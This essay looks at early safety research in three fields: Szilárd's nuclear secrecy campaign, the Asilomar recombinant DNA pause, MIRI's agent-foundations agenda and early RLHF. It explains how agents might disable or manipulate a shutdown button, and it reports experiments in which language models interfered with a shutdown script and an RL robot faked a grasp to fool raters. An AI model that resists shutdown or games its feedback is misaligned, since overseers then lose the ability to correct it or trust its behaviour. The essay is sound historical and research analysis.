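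Szilárd applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 without knowing of any element that could sustain one. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, writes on his blog, Restricted Data, that the patent mixed a good idea with many mistakes. Szilárd was right that neutrons could carry a chain reaction. But one of his main examples needed pairs of neutrons bound together, which carbon and beryllium would exchange for single ones. Each reaction would start only one more, so the process would not grow. In another example, beryllium gave off two ordinary neutrons for each one it absorbed, but that reaction uses up energy. An early version of the application came closer to the truth by describing a chain of ordinary neutrons and mentioning uranium and thorium, but Szilárd removed that passage.

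Szilárd could not have known about fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus in two, because nobody recognised it until late 1938. Enrico Fermi had already bombarded uranium with neutrons by 1935 and found odd radioactive products, but he did not realise that he was splitting nuclei. Physicists expected a nucleus to lose a particle or two, not to break apart. Szilárd wanted to test many elements, beginning with iridium, fifteen places from uranium in the periodic table. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked whether funding this plan would have led to an earlier discovery of fission, and Wellerstein said he did not know.

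Szilárd was clearer about the military danger. The British War Office turned down his request to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed in February 1936, after he warned of bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". Historians differ over what he wanted from the patent. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* presents it as an attempt to control how others used his work, while Wellerstein thinks Szilárd hoped to interest the British authorities enough to pay for research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for which Grace also wrote a long report on Szilárd, leaves the question open. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of conclusions that nobody had separately vetted, says the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

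In 1935 Szilárd also proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He expected many people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late", the same dilemma Collingridge described in his book 45 years later. The leading British physicists thought Szilárd's chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

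Szilárd's early work had almost no influence, and much of it was wrong. It mainly helped Szilárd himself. When he heard about fission in January 1939, he had been thinking about chain reactions for five years and could quickly tell which of his ideas applied.

### The secrecy campaign of 1939 and 1940

After the discovery of fission, physicists could test whether a chain reaction was plausible by measuring how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. If the average was no more than one, the reaction would die out, because some neutrons always escape or get absorbed without splitting another nucleus.

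Szilárd, by then in New York, asked Fermi to keep such results secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilárd later recalled that both of them wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilárd thought it meant preparing as though the possibility were real. Fermi eventually went along with the majority, and the group at Columbia University asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing the group's papers. Szilárd and his friends also persuaded a laboratory in Washington, leading British physicists and, despite his doubts, Niels Bohr to cooperate.

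Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to keep its results secret. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his team thought a bomb was many years away. They also doubted that everyone would respect a pact that seemed to them to come from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. A news release had also misled them into thinking that an American laboratory had already announced the crucial result. In April 1939 they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, which began to support research.

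Szilárd tried again after war broke out and had more success. In early 1940 he held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilárd asked him not to publish the result, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep it secret. Szilárd also convinced Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper. Without realising it, Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb, which was to use a reactor to make what physicists later called plutonium.

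Secrecy was still incomplete. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of Turner's process because they had not seen how it related to fission. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist who had discussed the problem with Szilárd, set up a committee to review fission papers before publication. Journal editors agreed to cooperate, and within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists could publish on the subject, without government involvement.

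### Whether Szilárd changed the outcome

If secrecy had a large effect, it was most likely through the carbon measurement. German scientists later made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI more cautiously concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may have mattered little because the project fell far behind for other reasons. The secrecy may have hindered the Allies too, since British researchers considered carbon an unlikely choice.

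His most famous effort probably mattered less. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and Roosevelt set up a small committee on uranium. Wellerstein doubts that the letter affected when the American bomb was ready. By 1941 the Americans had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to build in time for the war. British scientists disagreed, and one of them persuaded Vannevar Bush, who ran much of America's wartime research. Bush pushed for full production in 1942, and the first bombs were ready in July 1945.

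Whether any of this reduced risk depends on which risk is meant. Szilárd wanted to keep the bomb from Germany, partly by helping the Allies get it first. Anyone who thinks the danger was nuclear weapons in general would judge his help to the Allies differently.

Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign Szilárd's most important contribution, because it got physicists used to reviewing their papers for security. The Manhattan Project later absorbed this review system. The people who set it up expected it to be temporary, but governments kept much nuclear information secret long after the war. Collingridge advised people to avoid decisions like this one, which are easier to make than to reverse.

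### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the 1970s, biologists took more care to keep their decisions about recombinant DNA open to revision. Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, an instructor at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) describes Pollack's fear that the altered bacteria might cause cancer in people. Berg was annoyed, but after talking to colleagues he put the experiment on hold.

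The problem grew in 1973, when Herbert Boyer described methods that made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists at the conference where he spoke asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the Academy appointed a committee under Berg. In July 1974 the committee asked researchers everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried it most. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, these either used animal tumour viruses or could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The committee had no evidence that any of them would cause harm. Grace reports that everyone observed the moratorium, though some scientists disagreed with it.

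In February 1975 about 140 academic researchers met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should happen next. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, reports that journalists and company scientists also attended. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarises the two principles the participants agreed on: researchers should plan containment as part of every experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Most research could then resume, though the participants advised against a few especially dangerous experiments.

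The scientists had motives besides public safety. On the last evening, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained what might happen to them and their institutions if the research injured someone. Grace writes that his talk frightened the audience and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day. Many also wanted to act before the government did.

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines. These set out two kinds of containment, physical and biological, and required stronger combinations of them for riskier experiments. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, which required little more than standard good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, sealed cabinets and other measures used for the most dangerous microbes. Biological containment relied on organisms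 that would survive poorly outside the laboratory. Its lowest level, EK1, used an ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli* that rarely settles in the gut. For EK2, researchers weakened the bacteria so that no more than about one in 100 million should survive outside. EK3 required further tests to confirm this.

These rules bound only researchers with federal funding, but companies followed them voluntarily, as the National Academies reported.

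### The polyoma experiments

The NIH had based its containment levels on hazards that nobody had observed. In the late 1970s, a team led by Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe at the NIH tested one of the central fears, that bacteria carrying the genes of a tumour virus could infect an animal with the virus. They chose polyoma, which can cause tumours in newborn rodents and infects mice so easily that even a weak effect had a good chance of showing up.

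The team inserted the virus's complete DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they grow, and put the plasmid into weakened *E. coli*. They fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, and found no antibodies that would indicate a polyoma infection.

Other versions of the experiment did infect mice, when the team injected either viral DNA cut free from the plasmid or a bacterial virus that carried two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end. Both were much less infectious than polyoma itself, so many biologists concluded that moving a virus's genes into *E. coli* made them less dangerous. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon disagreed in *Nature*, and other critics cited their article as evidence that the results did not rule out risk.

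The experiment used mice as a proxy for people and polyoma as a proxy for every virus that might cause human cancer. It gave good evidence against the accident that had worried Pollack. It could not show what would happen with a different bacterium, or with a gene for a toxin, which can do harm without infecting cells.

The NIH relaxed its rules partly because American researchers had carried out more than 250 studies involving recombinant DNA by 1978 without the feared accidents. Biologists had also learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, so the new combinations were less unusual than they had seemed. The NIH substantially revised the rules in December 1978 and then changed them about every three months. In 1979 its advisory committee voted to exempt a wide range of *E. coli* experiments, though some scientists objected that important questions about risk remained open. Most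 recombinant DNA experiments soon needed only the lowest levels of containment.

Berg thinks that commercial prospects also mattered, because people lost interest in banning the research once it promised useful products, so it is hard to say how much of the change the experiments caused. But the experiments did give the NIH evidence about a danger that people could previously judge only by intuition.

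### The case for Asilomar, and the criticism

Scientists did almost everything the Asilomar organisers asked. They observed the moratorium, developed weakened bacteria and followed the guidelines. The process also improved general laboratory safety, which had suffered as people from other fields took up the work without training in handling microbes. Berg later wrote that the guidelines "have proved remarkably effective", as Quartz reports. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder*, the biosafety protocols agreed at the meeting are still in force in the United States and have greatly influenced rules elsewhere.

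But the hazards turned out to be close to non-existent, so nobody knows whether the precautions would have worked against real ones. Grace gives the example of dangerous organisms that escape about once a month, and better procedures that halve the chance of an escape. The procedures would prevent half of the harm if the organism caused a brief stomach ache, but would only delay the disaster by about a month if it could destroy civilisation. The weakened bacteria were also hardier than their designers had believed.

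It is also unclear whether the scientists would have stopped their research if it had looked more dangerous. Berg noticed that they recognised the risks of other people's experiments but not of their own. Pollack admitted to Grace that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake. Some participants believed that nobody should ever restrict science. James Watson, a discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the call for a moratorium but soon changed his mind and, at the end of the meeting, voted against the organisers' statement.

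Other critics object to what the meeting left out. The organisers excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people, and the historian Sheldon Krimsky complains that participants considered only the experiments they wanted to do and ignored commercial uses. Few experts in public health or the environment took part, and the public had no say. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, later imposed its own ban and then set up a review board of mostly non-scientists. Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, reply that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. A similar attempt to set policy for stem-cell research failed, and they say this was because people disagreed about ethics rather than laboratory hazards.

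A narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in three and a half days, but it also let people with a stake in the research decide which dangers to consider. Blue and Hogan (2024) see the same fault in the Future of Life Institute's work on AI. The institute held an invitation-only conference that produced the Asilomar AI Principles, and later called for a pause so that experts could develop rules.

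### How far the cases apply to AI

Neither case fully meets AI Impacts' criteria. Szilárd came close, though the bomb arrived eleven years after his patent. The dangers discussed at Asilomar were immediate. Baltimore told Grace that participants spent little time on anything more than five years away, and that he knew of nobody who had predicted the new methods. Asilomar is closer to the short study in the earlier illustration, because scientists paused for about seven months, discussed a technique they already had, and then adopted rules that they could loosen. The hazards proved much smaller than they had feared, and their mistake delayed some experiments and led to several years of extra precautions.

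Szilárd also had an advantage that people who study future AI methods lack. After the discovery of fission, the danger depended on a known physical mechanism, and a few laboratories could measure the relevant quantities. The control rods in Fermi's first reactor, which some writers on AI cite as an argument for early safety work, also relied on that knowledge. Researchers have no comparable way to measure whether a future AI system will pursue the wrong goals. Secrecy was also more practical in 1940, when one committee could review nearly every American paper on fission.

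The biologists had to persuade only a few laboratories. One public agency paid for most of the research, so a laboratory that ignored the guidelines could lose its funding. Private companies pay for much of the most advanced AI research, so no public funder has the same power over them. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that even in biology, stronger competition and commercial pressure would make a voluntary agreement harder to reach today.

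Funding does not fully explain why biologists complied, however. Nobody enforced the 1974 moratorium, and companies followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily. Grace reports that companies were often stricter than universities, because they had strong reasons to comply and more money to spend on safety. They could usually meet the guidelines by paying for better laboratories. AI companies also have money, but following a safety rule may mean giving up a lead over a competitor.

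## Agent theory written before the architecture was known

In 2014 MIRI began a research programme on the safety of machines more intelligent than people, when nobody knew how such a machine would work. This was a harder task than Szilárd or the biologists at Asilomar had attempted. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) introduced the programme together with six supporting papers. The programme became known as agent foundations because it studied how any agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to achieve goals, should reason.

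### Why MIRI did not wait

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, accept that most of the work of making machine intelligence safe cannot begin without a working design. But they argue that researchers can understand what problem a system should solve before the system exists, and that only understanding why a particular system will solve it has to wait.

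Soares and Fallenstein use chess as their example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers can learn from Shannon's idea what their shortcuts should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted something similar for general intelligence, and thought it would help whether intelligent machines arrived in ten years or a hundred.

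Early agent theorists chose problems that few others were studying, that researchers could start on immediately, and that mattered more for safety than for making AI powerful. They also looked for problems that people could not safely hand over to AI systems. For example, a capable machine could improve computer vision without much risk, but a machine with a reason to deceive its makers should not do the research on preventing deception.

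Several of the problems are gaps in existing theories of rational choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose the players are two copies of one program. Under standard causal reasoning, each copy should still betray the other, because neither can affect the other's choice. But the copies must make the same choice, so if one cooperates, both do. Another problem arises when an agent designs a successor more intelligent than itself. The agent can't predict everything the successor would do, or it would already be as intelligent. It has to trust the successor on more general grounds, and results in logic going back to Gödel make such trust hard to justify by proof.

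Soares and Fallenstein admit that early work may turn out to be irrelevant, but think that making no preparations is a much larger risk. Like Everitt's earthquake analogy, this argument justifies preparing but doesn't show that these were the right preparations. MIRI was relying on its results holding for agents in general, and therefore for whatever agent somebody eventually built.

### The shutdown problem

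The clearest test of this approach is the problem of building an agent that lets people switch it off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent that maximises expected utility. Its utility function gives every outcome a score, and it takes the action with the highest average score, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Almost any agent of this kind has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can usually score higher if it keeps running.

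"Corrigibility" defines a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. Such an agent also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and ensures that any new agents it builds are corrigible too.

Penalising deception leaves the agent with its original reason to deceive, so it will look for forms of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. Making the agent uncertain about its goals doesn't solve the problem either. If programmers told it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies them, it might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

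Soares and colleagues therefore try to remove the reason itself. In their model, the agent acts, sees whether anyone has pressed its shutdown button, and acts again. It has one utility function for normal operation, *N*, which the programmers know may be flawed, and another, *S*, which rewards shutting down. The simplest design uses *N* if nobody presses the button and *S* if somebody does.

An agent that values normal operation and shutdown differently may have a reason to interfere with its shutdown button. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 2, with an even chance that somebody presses the button. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If disabling the button reduces the value of normal operation by 1, the agent gets 9 by disabling it, so it does. Raising the value of shutdown to 20 creates the opposite problem. Leaving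 the button alone is now worth 15, but frightening people into pressing it is worth 20. The programmers could set both values to 10, but that works only until circumstances change. If the agent wins a lottery and normal operation becomes worth 50, it will again want to stop people from pressing the button.

A correction term, adapted from a method by Stuart Armstrong called utility indifference, adjusts the value of shutdown to match. For a first action *a*, the agent's utility is *N* if nobody presses the button and *S* + *f*(*a*) if somebody does, where

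*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press, *a*] − E[*S* | press, *a*].

Here E[*N* | no press, *a*] is the score the agent expects from normal operation if it takes action *a* and nobody presses the button, and the other term is the score it expects from *S* if somebody does. The correction *f*(*a*) adds the first score and subtracts the second. The agent's expected utility is then E[*N* | no press, *a*] whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will sacrifice no utility to change the chance of a press. Once somebody has pressed the button, *f*(*a*) is a fixed amount that no later action can change, so the agent still shuts down, because that scores highest on *S*.

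The proposal fails in two ways. First, the agent has no reason to keep its ability to shut down. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose software that obeys the shutdown button takes slightly more effort to write, so normal operation is worth 9.99 instead of 10. If somebody presses the button, *S* gives 0 when the machinery stops and −1,000 when it doesn't. For the disobedient software the correction is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, which cancels the punishment and leaves the agent with 10. For the obedient software the correction is 9.99, which leaves the agent with 9.99. The agent therefore writes the disobedient software to gain a hundredth of a point, and would do the same if the punishment were a million.

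A coin toss illustrates the second failure. The agent gets 10 points for heads and none for tails, so if it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[*N* | no press] is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 points after tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might plan to do something destructive after any bad news, so that people would press the button for it.

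*Utility indifference*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, lists three conditions for a good switch. The agent should want to preserve the switch, should not want to prevent people from using it, and should not want to cause them to use it. The 2015 formula violates each condition in at least some cases. Armstrong's own version avoids violating the first condition, but it makes the agent act as though it had false beliefs, so the agent takes bad gambles.

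Soares and colleagues thought better counterfactual reasoning might repair the second failure. The agent would estimate what would happen if nobody pressed the button, instead of what is likely to be true given that nobody pressed it. The first failure looked harder to repair, because the method works by compensating the agent for shutdown. They also did not know how much effort an agent should put into preserving its off switch. If it had to preserve the switch above all else, it might use enormous resources checking it repeatedly.

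The result is useful mainly as a warning, since it shows that a plausible solution produces the behaviour it was meant to prevent. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* emphasises that the proofs need no assumption more unusual than expected utility maximisation. They therefore apply to any agent that maximises expected utility, however it is built, but may have little bearing on one that doesn't.

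### Logical induction

The agenda's strongest theorem concerns logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things a reasoner could in principle work out. For example, a person may know how to calculate the 87,653rd digit of π without knowing whether it is odd or even. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty because it requires a reasoner to be at least as confident in a statement's consequences as in the statement itself. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 should therefore already be certain of every theorem that follows from the same axioms.

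*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's beliefs as market prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50 per cent. While trading goes on, a slow process keeps proving theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader who uses an efficient strategy and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits from its prices. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to work out each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

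This condition has many consequences, and the proofs mostly work by describing a trader who would get rich if the consequence were false. Suppose the price of a statement kept swinging below 40 cents and back above 60 cents forever. A trader could buy one share whenever the price fell below 40 cents and sell it whenever the price rose above 60, gaining at least 20 cents per swing without ever holding more than one share. Since no such trader can exist, every price must eventually settle. Similarly, if a statement and its denial together cost 80 cents, a trader can buy both and make 20 cents without knowing what the statement means.

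Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the condition. Their program learns to recognise theorems that follow a pattern long before the slow process proves them. If the distant digits of π have no pattern that an efficient trader could find, it learns to assign a 10 per cent probability to a particular one being a 7. It can also assign sensible probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. A statement such as "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents" would have no stable price if traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents. The program allows only strategies that change gradually as prices change, which guarantees that a stable set of prices exists.

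The theorem is much less useful for building AI systems than this list suggests. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the program is not for practical use. It runs extremely slowly, and although its beliefs are guaranteed to become good eventually, nobody can calculate in general how long that will take, so a builder has no guarantee about an answer needed by a given date. The program also cannot focus its computation on a question its user cares about, and it does not make decisions. Even a perfect version would only reason well, which does not ensure good goals.

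The theorem does provide a standard, as Shannon's full search does for chess. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which no computer can run either. Statisticians commonly use Solomonoff's basic idea, which is to consult many predictors, reward the accurate ones and penalise complexity. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that logical induction would also lead to practical methods. So far its influence is easiest to see in other theoretical work. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) builds on it and calls it the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty.

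### Karnofsky's objections

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had questioned the value of such work before the agenda existed. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, proposed research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AGI if it behaved unexpectedly. Tallinn conceded that the value of such tools was hard to judge because nobody knew how much would happen before anyone needed them, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

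The following year he published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a long critique of MIRI, which was then called the Singularity Institute. He doubted that any theory could make it safe to switch on an AGI that maximised a supposedly friendly utility function, since the theory might contain a mistake. He also thought the institute's picture of the future depended on many separate assumptions all being true.

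Holden Karnofsky's best-known objection to the Singularity Institute was that it ignored the difference between tools and agents. His example, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than a person can, but it shows them to the user and doesn't try to make the car follow them. If people could build very capable AI as a tool, many of the problems of controlling an agent would never arise.

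Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, replied that Karnofsky's objections were either right or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing, and he put the point about tools in the second group. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, argued that calling a system a tool does not make the mathematics of a safe design much easier. In the same discussion, a systems administrator said that he writes a program to answer a question, then lets it act on its answers with as little human input as possible once it has proved reliable. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, argues that agents have an economic advantage because they are better at getting things done, and can also learn better by choosing which data to collect.

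Both sides were partly right. Large language models first became popular as systems that answered questions, which fits Karnofsky's description fairly well. Companies then connected them to other software and let them carry out long tasks, much as the administrator would have expected. Karnofsky was right that very capable AI need not begin as an agent with a fixed utility function, but the tool stage did not last, so research on agents was still needed.

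When the agenda appeared, a commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raised another objection. He doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the capabilities existed. In his experience, even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

### Christiano's alternative

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had written theoretical papers for MIRI, developed this objection into a rival strategy. In his essay *Prosaic AI alignment* (2016), he considered the possibility that people would build AGI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, mainly by greatly scaling up existing kinds of machine learning. He called this "prosaic" AGI and argued that safety researchers should concentrate on it.

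Christiano argued that prosaic AGI was worth studying even if it was not the most likely kind. If it was possible, it could arrive relatively soon, leaving researchers little time to prepare. They could also begin immediately, because they could run experiments on the methods it would use. He expected much of the work to remain useful even if a new discovery changed AI, since new systems would probably still involve learning and optimisation. If researchers found that they could not make prosaic AGI safe, that finding would also be useful, because it would strengthen the case for coordination to avoid building it.

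This research is conditional, and Christiano openly accepted the condition. MIRI tried to avoid depending on a particular method by working more abstractly, but its theory was still most useful if future systems resembled ideal agents closely enough for its theorems to apply. Christiano's condition was easier to check as AI developed. It also gave researchers something to test, which led to the work on learning from human preferences.

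MIRI had already begun to divide its effort by July 2016, when *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda, on advanced machine learning systems, and a plan to spend about half of MIRI's research time on it. The agenda's two main problems were how to choose the right kind of objective for a learning system and how to avoid unwanted behaviour even when the objective contains mistakes.

### What happened when language models took over

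In its December 2020 strategy update, *2020 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI reported a failure in newer research that it had begun around 2017 and mostly kept private. Progress had been slower than its leaders hoped, and they decided to look for other plans. Work on agent foundations continued, though the update is easy to misread as a verdict on it.

The larger change came with MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, which put policy first, communication second and research third. MIRI's leaders no longer expected technical research to solve alignment in time, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more capable than people. MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team later that year. Soares and Yudkowsky's book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues for a halt. One of its main arguments is that companies grow AI systems through training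 without understanding what results, which is roughly the situation that the 2014 agenda was meant to prevent.

Some researchers still defend theoretical work. John Wentworth, an independent researcher who studies the foundations of agency, argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that early AGI may fail to solve alignment for stronger systems by producing research that looks good but is wrong. On that view, people still need enough theory to recognise a bad answer. Decision theorists also still work on the shutdown problem. Some now treat it as an engineering problem, asking how to design an agent that behaves well rather than what a rational agent ought to do.

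Schlatter and colleagues reported in 2025 that some language models interfered with a shutdown script so they could continue a set of tasks, though how often depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. Nobody had given these models a utility function that valued staying on. They may have interfered because training rewarded them for finishing tasks, or because they misunderstood which instruction should come first. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the prediction that capable systems may resist shutdown than for MIRI's explanation of why they would.

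### Three explanations for the small uptake

Other researchers used parts of the agenda. In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong adapted the idea of indifference for reinforcement learning, so that interrupting a system would not teach it to avoid interruptions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research plan from DeepMind, draws on problem definitions from many researchers, including Soares and Fallenstein. The word "corrigible" also came into general use in AI safety. But the parts that others adopted are mostly ways of stating problems, and developers do not use the agenda's theorems to build language models.

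Wrong assumptions best explain the case of the shutdown formula. It requires programmers to write down *N* and *S* and add a correction to one of them. A language model has billions of numbers adjusted by training, and no line of code stores its goals. Soares and colleagues partly expected this and wrote in 2015 that the eventual framework would quite likely "look nothing like" theirs. They hoped the insight would carry over even if the formula didn't, and to some extent it has. A developer who compensates a system for being interrupted still has to ask whether this will make the system indifferent to whether its off switch works.

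The agenda was more accurate about values. Soares and Fallenstein thought it implausible that anyone could write out human intentions in a machine-readable form, and expected systems to learn them from data. They also warned that a machine could understand what people want without wanting it too. Language models have made that understanding much easier to achieve, so the remaining part of the problem is getting a machine to want what people want.

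Lack of time is a more plausible explanation for the agenda as a whole. ChatGPT was released only eight years after the agenda was published, and MIRI, a small institute, gave half of its research time to something else after the first two years. Theory may also have the serial depth that Ord describes, where each result depends on earlier ones and extra people cannot speed up the work much. Logical induction came within two years, which suggests the problems were not hopeless. But supporters of any unfinished programme can say it needed more time, and nobody has shown that ten more years would have produced something a developer could use.

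Some results may still turn out to be useful. Logical induction is the best candidate, because it does not assume that an AI system has a utility function or a particular architecture. AI systems that do mathematics, or predict what other programs will do, constantly have to deal with logical uncertainty. A developer might one day want to know whether such a system's confidence is justified before a proof is available, and the theorem describes what good confidence would look like. Developers would still need a version that gives guarantees within a known time. Ten years after publication, there is no sign that they use logical induction. They still might, since theories sometimes go unused for much longer before someone applies them. But someone deciding in 2014 whether to fund the work could reasonably have counted a delay of that length against it.

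## Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a goal that a programmer has written. It began as safety research using video games and simulated robots, and within five years OpenAI was using it to train language models for its customers. It is the clearest case of early safety work changing how companies build AI. It also suited Christiano's strategy of preparing for prosaic AGI.

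In 2017, reinforcement learning worked best when software could calculate the reward, as in a game that keeps score, but most useful tasks have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer would have to define a clean table in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough definition often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anybody wanted. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, connected this difficulty with the wider worry that AI systems will pursue goals that differ from people's. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the reason for the work more bluntly, saying that getting a complex goal slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour, so it would be safer if people did not have to write goals at all.

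### How the 2017 method works

Other researchers had already trained agents on human comparisons, but in much simpler settings. The main obstacle to going further was cost, because an agent may need thousands of hours of practice to learn a game, and nobody can afford to pay a person to rate all of it. Christiano and colleagues asked people to judge less than 1 per cent of the agent's behaviour, and trained a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict how they would judge the rest.

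The agent begins by acting at random. Software picks two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person chooses the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The researchers fit the reward model to all the choices so far. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent to earn more of the reward that the model predicts. As the agent improves, people compare clips of its new behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

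The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip. If these add up to *R*₁ for the first clip and *R*₂ for the second, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

*P*(first preferred) = exp(*R*₁) / [exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)].

If the two totals are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If the first is higher by 1, it is 73 per cent, and if the first is higher by 3, it is 95 per cent. Only the difference matters, as in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Fitting the model means adjusting it to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. People sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so the team also assumed that one choice in ten was random.

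The team asked for comparisons because people found it hard to give consistent scores. They also trained several reward models at once and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on about 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, people gave credit for any progress towards passing another car, and the agent did better than one trained on the game's own score. In Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The team estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, and the computing about $25.

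In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it after about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The robot practiced for about 70 hours in simulation. OpenAI reports that its researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip, and that the resulting backflip was less elegant. This was more a demonstration than a controlled test, since the researchers supplied the feedback themselves and judged the backflips by eye.

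The early experiments also produced two failures that became more important later. When the team collected all the feedback at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless identical rallies. In another experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Because the researchers had noticed that the grasp was fake, they could fix the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

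### From simulated robots to language models

Christiano wanted to use the method on language models almost immediately. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), his defence of the work, he recalls that he and Alec Radford built a prototype in mid-2017, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. He had hoped for a working version by the first half of 2018. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving finished one in 2019, after building a lot of new software.

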